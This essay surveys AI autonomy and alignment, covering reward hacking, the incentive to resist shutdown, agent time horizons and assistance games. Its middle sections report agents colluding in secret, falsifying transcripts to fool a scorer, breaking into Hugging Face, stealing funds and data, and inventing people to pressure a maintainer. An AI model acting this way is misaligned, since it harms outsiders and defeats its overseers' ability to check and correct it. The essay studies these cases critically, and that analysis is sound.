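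Greater capability sometimes helped. One proxy reward in the game Riverraid favored surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. When another Riverraid proxy penalized jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm, but longer training eventually did. Whether a more capable agent exploits a flaw can therefore depend on how it has improved.

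Choosing a proxy that closely follows the true reward may not prevent this. In most of these environments the two were strongly correlated, and agents still exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a policy that people had already approved. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%, so detectors like these couldn't replace the human checks that autonomy removes.

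Later work extended the argument to language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that models trained by RLHF often produce text that the learned reward function rates very highly but human raters rate badly. It predicts that specifying rewards correctly will become harder as models produce more complex work and get better at exploiting mistakes in the rewards.

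Marklund and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and always finds the policy that scores best. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. To define a catastrophe, they compare two robots that have no information about what the user wants. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but does little harm. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a randomly chosen reward function, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognizable. An outcome is catastrophic if its value to the user falls below a threshold set between the values of the outcomes these two robots produce.

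Under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective of this kind provably leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophic outcome. The designer could avoid this only by building an impractically large amount of information about the user's preferences into the objective. If she supplies this information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice conveys at most one bit.

Limiting the agent's capability also prevents the catastrophe, and the right limit produces good results for the user. The household robot whose proxy counted only cooking also helped its user up to a point. No real system finds the best policy every time, and users can revise objectives that aren't working, so we can't use the theorem to judge how close current systems are to the dangerous level. Marklund and colleagues describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign.

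### Gaining resources and avoiding interruption

Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power or information, and nearly all are harder to reach if the agent is switched off. An agent may therefore try to gain resources or avoid interruption even if nobody gave it those goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, called these tendencies "basic AI drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise.

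The incentive to disable an off switch is stronger for longer tasks. If there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody stops the robot, it will finish a one-step task 99% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Disabling the switch therefore raises its chance of success by one percentage point on the short task and 63 on the long one. If its only objective is to finish, it will prefer to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death or desire for power.

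A robot will resist being switched off only if it can foresee the interruption and prevent it, and a dishwasher can do neither. The robot's objective also has to be fixed and give no weight to the user's wish to stop it. A robot that is uncertain about the objective may let the user switch it off, because her decision suggests that it was doing something wrong.

This argument was mostly theoretical for a long time. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, said the agents had worked to get better internet access partly because it might be useful in general.

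### Coherent goals or a hot mess

A machine has to pursue one objective consistently to exploit a proxy or protect itself from interruption. Hägele and colleagues suggest that capable systems may fail less often in this way than as a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. They measured how much of models' error is of each kind.

For example, suppose a robot should toast bread for four minutes. One robot always toasts it for six, while another toasts it for two minutes half the time and six minutes the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first robot's error is all bias, which is the distance between its average behaviour and the target. The second robot is right on average, so its error is all variance, the scatter around its own average. In general,

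error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

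The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, the models' ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

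If they are right, the danger from strong search and from instrumental incentives is smaller than it seems. But the risk of leaving a system unchecked remains, because the 63.4% calculation assumes scattered errors. Averaging several answers can reduce the scatter. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. But averaging doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated, such as a robot puréeing tomatoes.

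Hägele and colleagues themselves give the most important reply. They divide bias into two parts: how far the system departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. They worry that it would come to dominate in other settings, because greater capability could remove both the variance and the first part of the bias without correcting the training objective. Their experiments are therefore weak evidence about systems with a badly chosen training objective, where a coherent wrong objective is most likely.

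Tests that offer models a way to cheat have found both consistent and inconsistent cheating. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra cheated on tedious calculations every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only some of the mathematics episodes. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer models may have a different mix of consistent and inconsistent errors.

### Whether people will allow the autonomy

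Even if autonomy is dangerous, people may decide not to give machines much of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people and organizations will keep control of AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of people's work. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did.

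Part of their evidence is that AI has spread slowly where mistakes are serious. They reviewed about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about driving. After a few hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero could play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved with experience, but took over two decades because developers could only expand testing as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and regard it as a major obstacle to useful AI agents. In a later paper, described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and others propose measuring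 agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

Narayanan said in an interview with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that ordinary markets and regulation can deal with safety. Companies lose customers when their products fail, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a dangerous medical device off the market.

But some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggest that caution can come too late. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why organizations adopt complex models slowly, yet hospitals were already using the tool when it failed. They also mention the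 curbs on automated trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010. Learning from accidents works less well when the harm is permanent than when people can recover.

Regulation also doesn't cover every use. A company may not need anyone's permission to let a coding agent change its internal software. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adapt. Slow adoption doesn't protect against a careless user who lets an agent run unsupervised, either.

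Critics have challenged the forecast itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can make it safe by controlling it without aligning it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But it argues that AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology has, and that this is the real issue.

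### Whether capable systems understand their users better

Greater capability should also help a system understand its instructions. If a user asks for tea, a capable language model can guess that she wants good tea leaves. If she asks for toast while making soup, it can guess that she still wants the soup. This would prevent many of the failures caused by incomplete instructions. It is also consistent with the surface experiment, in which larger models got better at aiming for the right point.

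A system can understand what its user wants and still pursue something else. If designers reward a robot whenever a detector registers toast, it may learn to maximize toast even though it knows its user is waiting for soup. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's designs just after writing that it shouldn't.

Understanding people better can even make a mismatch worse. The therapy chatbot had to read people well to recognize and target the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Better understanding helps only if the system's objective depends on what the user wants, so that learning more about the user changes what the system tries to do.

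## How long AI agents now work alone, and what they have done unasked

AI agents can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023, and some users let them run for longer between checks. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice for more than a week. Published reports describe this and other cases in detail, but give little idea of how often agents do such things.

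### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

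A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and p is the model's chance of success. If h is two hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its chance reaches 99% only on tasks of about 73 seconds. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so the real ones may be steeper or flatter. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

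METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The horizon therefore measures capability, and a model with a long horizon may still have very little autonomy.

METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimate for GPT-5 was only 137 minutes on an earlier set of tasks, so individual figures are rough, but the trend is clearer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

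By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, a few results can change the estimate by many hours.

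In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks AI can complete, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

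Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and models do worse without them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks that need judgment. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

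Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the time horizon is a poor guide to how long a user can safely leave an agent alone with messy work.

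### How long agents run between checks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how long the agent works in each turn. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

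The growth was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting the agent with more ambitious work. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Among its own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

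Users who approve fewer steps may still be supervising the agent. Newcomers let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Instead of approving each action, they stepped in when something looked wrong, which works if they notice the problem before the agent does something irreversible. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through its public interface as irreversible, although it used Claude to make that judgment.

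These figures cover one company's products and predate most of the models in the cases below. More recently, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff there told METR that research still advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

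### The attack on Hugging Face

Tests can give agents much more autonomy than users do. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had been running for days. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

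METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method.

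They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Some learned to falsify entries in their own transcripts, and at least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small tests of this. Others searched for clues about how the scorer worked, which led about 700 agents into the attack. These agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

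The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked the method, so they could have submitted the flag on the first day and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the attack did not improve their scores.

That mistake explains why the agents kept going, but not why they were willing to cheat. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined because it might help the other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. It continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

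The tasks were partly to blame. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. An agent given one of these impossible tasks should have reported that the task couldn't be done.

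Training seems to have made the agents less likely to do that. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it. The agents had apparently learned to pursue a passing score, which is only a proxy for solving the exercise as instructed. The impossible tasks exposed this wrong objective.

OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. One of its teams had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't realize what it meant. The software OpenAI uses elsewhere to monitor models' reasoning wasn't running on these evaluations. The company says that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as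 much as security.

METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The researchers caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation depends on what OpenAI told them.

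### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found agents acting against real people. AISI had asked the agents to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. It gave them internet access to download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

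AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

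Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Five other models took none in their 44 runs, about nine each. Nine runs are too few to rule out such behavior, since a model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would have nine clean ones 13% of the time. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

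AISI's own mistakes explain part of what happened. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

AISI couldn't establish whether the agent mistakenly believed that everyone it met was part of a simulation or was willing to deceive real people. Anthropic later reviewed the case and found, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), that once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from it, even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

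### Smaller cases and their causes

OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October 2026 and rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details. The table adds one case from Anthropic (Associated Press) and one from Meta (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are going rogue*).

| Developer | Task | What the agent did | Most likely cause |
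|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A task that required a purchase | Paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet that it had found | Wrong objective |
| OpenAI (critical) | Find public information | Entered an organization's internal system, changed it, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell the evaluators | Wrong objective |
| OpenAI (critical) | A task involving hospital-bed data | Got past a block on a government website and took 24 years of data | Wrong objective |
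| OpenAI | A task to complete without web access | Reached the internet through outside services, and kept improving its method after the task was over | Wrong objective |
| Meta | A cybersecurity test | Broke into a real company's systems and changed them | Misconfigured test |
| Anthropic | Invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Plain error |

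The entries in the last column are judgments based on short descriptions, and some could be wrong. The agent with the wallet considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was probably abandoned and somebody would steal it anyway. This looks like a system that puts finishing the task above respecting limits. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the work didn't consistently flag what the agent had done, so further training could have reinforced the behavior. The fourth case fits less well, because an agent aiming only to finish its task would have had no reason to continue afterwards.

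Meta's agent had internet access because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test. If the agent thought the company was part of the exercise, it did what the testers asked but to the wrong target. The police tip, which the police system marked as spam, doesn't seem to have served any hidden objective. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on real web pages, and one of those pages had a form for reporting information about unsolved murders.

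According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, while Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured tests. But a misconfigured test explains only how an agent could reach a real system, and the agent may still have had information showing that the system was off limits. Mythos 5 targeted real people in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

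### Pauses and a delayed release

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the monitor raises a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works as planned, the time between effective checks falls from days to less than an hour for anything the monitor detects.

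In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A few days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI said the model had become much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorized behaviour (Boston 25 News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

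This is the clearest sign so far that a developer can make a model more capable without making it safe to leave unsupervised. To tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra or OpenAI had simply raised its standard after the summer's problems, one would need to know how often each model overstepped on the same tasks.

### How often it happens

Most of these cases come from tests or training. In the two best-documented ones, the tasks were very hard or impossible and the evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards, conditions that ordinary users rarely create.

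The number of incidents also means little without the number of uneventful runs. Parekh quotes a report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. Twenty thousand incidents would be one in 50 if the companies had run a million agents, and one in 50,000 if they had run a billion. METR's transcripts don't give a rate either, because OpenAI selected them for signs that the agents had taken part. They would exclude a run in which an agent found its task impossible and gave up. AISI's figures are more useful because they include uneventful runs.

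Published counts can also be too low, since nobody knows how many incidents remain unnoticed. OpenAI's list had 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and the company identified or published them months later.

The developers, which sell these models, give mixed assessments. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that today's models make a loss of control possible. Anthropic considers the cases it disclosed in October less serious than its earlier ones and says their real consequences were minimal, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. It also says its newer models are less likely to behave as Mythos 5 did.

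In a test that OpenAI built after the attack, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's most reassuring figure, but if these additions cut the rate of break-ins from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, ten million runs with them would still produce 1,000 break-ins. A company that builds its own agent on the same model also can't count on the improvement, because it comes from the instructions and software around the model.

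## Value alignment as a game in which only the human knows the objective

Instructions and monitoring can limit what an AI agent does, but they do not change its objective. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, and tighter restrictions would not have changed that aim. Another approach is to build a machine whose only objective is to get its user what she wants, and which must infer what that is from her behaviour.

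### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high return. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including the function that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal, so the algorithm needs another rule to choose among them. Ng and Russell's rule favours functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

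A machine that only has to imitate a person may not need to learn her true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do nearly as well as the expert it watched, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. An assistant usually needs to know more about what she wants, because its abilities differ from hers. For example, a cook who can't purée tomatoes never demonstrates how much she likes them puréed, which an assistant that can purée them would need to know.

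Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using IRL alone for value alignment. The first is that the robot would end up seeking coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the person's reward.

The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes the person does her task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. If she knows the robot is learning, she might explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the steam button does, or make a cup itself and get it wrong. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the robot only observes.

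A robot that assumes nobody is teaching it can misread even a perfectly rational person. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point she can place a block on top of the others or at their side. If she wants shape A, only the side will do. If she wants shape B, both moves are equally good, so the robot assumes she would pick either half the time. Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure of A, and she places the block at the side:

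A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

B: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

new probability of A: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.33

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it adds the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would have been worse, because it would have made the robot certain of B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, none of her moves leads to shape A. A robot that expected her to choose informative moves could avoid this mistake.

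### The assistance game

To allow for teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person and the robot as two players on the same team. They named their game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and many later papers call it an assistance game. Its elements are:

- S, the set of states of the world, such as the 18 states of the food in the simulated kitchen.
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the human and to the robot. These can differ, as when only the robot can toast bread.
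- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′ if the players take actions a_H and a_R in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible objectives. One of them, θ, is the true one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability that the game begins in state s₀ with objective θ. Both players know these probabilities.
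- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and an objective drawn at random. The human and the robot both see the state, but only the human sees the objective. At each step, they each choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which would reveal the objective. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest average discounted return.

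Because the players share one reward, the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. The cook gains by teaching the robot whenever that would make it more useful to her, and the robot gains by learning from her. Economists study a related problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for a worker with desires of his own. The robot in the game has no desires of its own, so it can act against the cook's interests only because it doesn't know θ.

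The game assumes that the robot maximizes the shared reward. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though its reward in training was correct, so a developer who wants a robot that fits the assumption has to solve that problem first. The game also assumes that the cook knows her own objective and that P₀ gives that objective a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so if the robot starts with a probability of zero for risotto, nothing she does will raise it.

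*AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits the idea of assistance games to an earlier work, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, in which Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an assistant that sees the user's actions but not her goal, and tries to maximize her reward. They tested it on people in two computer games. In one, players fetched objects from a grid of rooms while the assistant opened doors for them. Two versions of the assistant saved people 55% and 51% of their actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, 12 graduate students cooked any of eight recipes, and the assistant saved them 64% or 54% of their actions, depending on the version. Fern and colleagues didn't let it pour ingredients, because pouring can't be undone.

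Their assistant treats the user as part of the environment. She follows a policy that depends on her goal and the current state, and the assistant tries to learn it. The model gives her no reason to change her behavior to help the assistant learn faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave her that reason by making her a player in the game.

### Paperclips and staples

They show what difference this makes with a game of two moves. A human makes some office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes some. The objective θ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much weight she puts on paperclips, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth

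θp + (1 − θ)q

At first the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that uses IRL infers that θ is below 0.5. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can plan as if θ were equal to its average over that range, 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth only 50, so it makes 90 staples. They are worth 45.9 to her, which brings the total for both turns to 46.92.

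She does better by making one of each. Someone considering just her own turn would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's, which brings the total to 51.

The same comparison shows when this is worth doing. Counting both turns, her three choices bring:

two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

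one of each: 1 + 50 = 51

two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ

One of each is at least as good as two staples if 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, which means θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446. It is at least as good as two paperclips if 92θ ≤ 51, which means θ ≤ 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds she should make one of each.

If the robot comes to expect this, it has no reason to change its replies. One of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still 0.5. Two staples now mean that θ is below 0.446, which makes 90 staples look even better than before. So neither player can do better by changing policy while the other's policy stays the same.

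IRL is therefore the robot's best response to a human who acts as if she were alone, but she can do better by teaching a robot that uses IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate IRL's assumption that they act as if alone. The gain in this example is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, her average reward is 69 when she considers only her own turn and 69.27 when she teaches, because only 11% of the values fall between the thresholds.

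### Teaching a robot to find its way

Their simulated navigation task is a richer test. A teacher steered a robot around a grid before the robot acted alone. The reward at each place depended on its distance from several landmarks, and the robot had to learn the value of each landmark, which could be negative.

They compared two kinds of teacher. The expert collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration, so it went straight to the best place and stayed there. The robot learned where that place was but little about the rest of the map. The instructive teacher chose the path τ that maximized

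φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how close the path τ comes to each landmark, summed over its steps, and φ(τ) · θ is the path's total reward. φ_θ is the average value of φ that the robot would expect from someone with the objective θ, so the second term penalizes paths that would mislead the robot. η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to avoid misleading it. On a map with two good areas, the instructive teacher visited both.

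Robots with an instructive teacher did better on all three measures, including regret, with both 3 and 10 landmarks. These robots still used standard IRL and assumed the teacher was an expert, so the improvement came entirely from the teacher's choice of path.

A further test varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected behaviour somewhere between random and optimal. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it. One that expects optimal behaviour also has trouble, because many objectives lead to the same optimal path. The teacher then has no way to tell the robot which objective is the right one, a problem similar to the one faced by the person building shape A.

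Both teachers were algorithms, and the instructive one knew exactly how the robot learned. The experiment shows how much a robot could gain from good teaching, but not whether people would teach this way.

### Solving the game

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because the robot's best action depends on what the cook will do, which depends on what she thinks the robot believes about her recipe, which the robot has to guess, and so on. Fisac and colleagues explain that this recursion is endless in general, but that it can be avoided if both players are rational and can coordinate perfectly before the game starts.

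Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that can't see the whole state of the world and has to act on a belief about it. An imaginary coordinator replaces the two players. It sees everything in the kitchen except which recipe the cook wants. At each step it gives the robot an action and gives the cook a rule, such as "if you want soup, chop the tomatoes; if you want salad, chop the spinach". The cook follows the part for the recipe she wants. The coordinator sees what she does, updates its belief about the recipe and issues the next instructions.

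The best policy for the coordinator yields the best pair of policies for the players. In this problem, each hidden state combines a world state and an objective, so a kitchen with 18 world states and two recipes has 36 hidden states. The robot can choose the best action from its current belief and the current state, so it doesn't need to remember everything the cook has done.

This is far easier than the general problem of planning for a team whose members all hold private information, because in an assistance game only the human has any, and she learns all of it at the start.

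But a real kitchen has no coordinator. The reduction assumes that the players agree on every rule before the cook knows what she wants, and that both then keep to the agreement. The office game shows what can happen if they don't. Two staples naturally mean "make staples", but a pair could also settle on the reverse code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". If the person cares only about staples (θ = 0), the natural code gives a reward of 92 and the reverse code 90. If she uses the natural code and the robot uses the reverse one, the robot makes 90 paperclips and she has only the two staples she made herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a set policy, although they think the solutions might help to train people as teachers.

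The reduction is also expensive. A rule has to say what the cook does under every possible objective, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The coordinator has

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

actions to choose from, where the bars mean "the number of". If the cook has four actions (three kinds of cutting, and waiting) and the robot six, two recipes give 4² × 6 = 96. Ten recipes give more than six million, at every step.

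### A cheaper way to plan

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of this work is unnecessary. The standard method for POMDPs plans backwards from the last step. It uses a Bellman update, which calculates the value of acting now from the value of what comes next. By the time the method considers a given step, it already knows how each of the robot's plans would continue after each thing the cook might do. The cook knows her recipe, so her best action can be calculated directly:

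value of the plan = reward now + γ × max over a_H of (average value of the plan's continuation after a_H)

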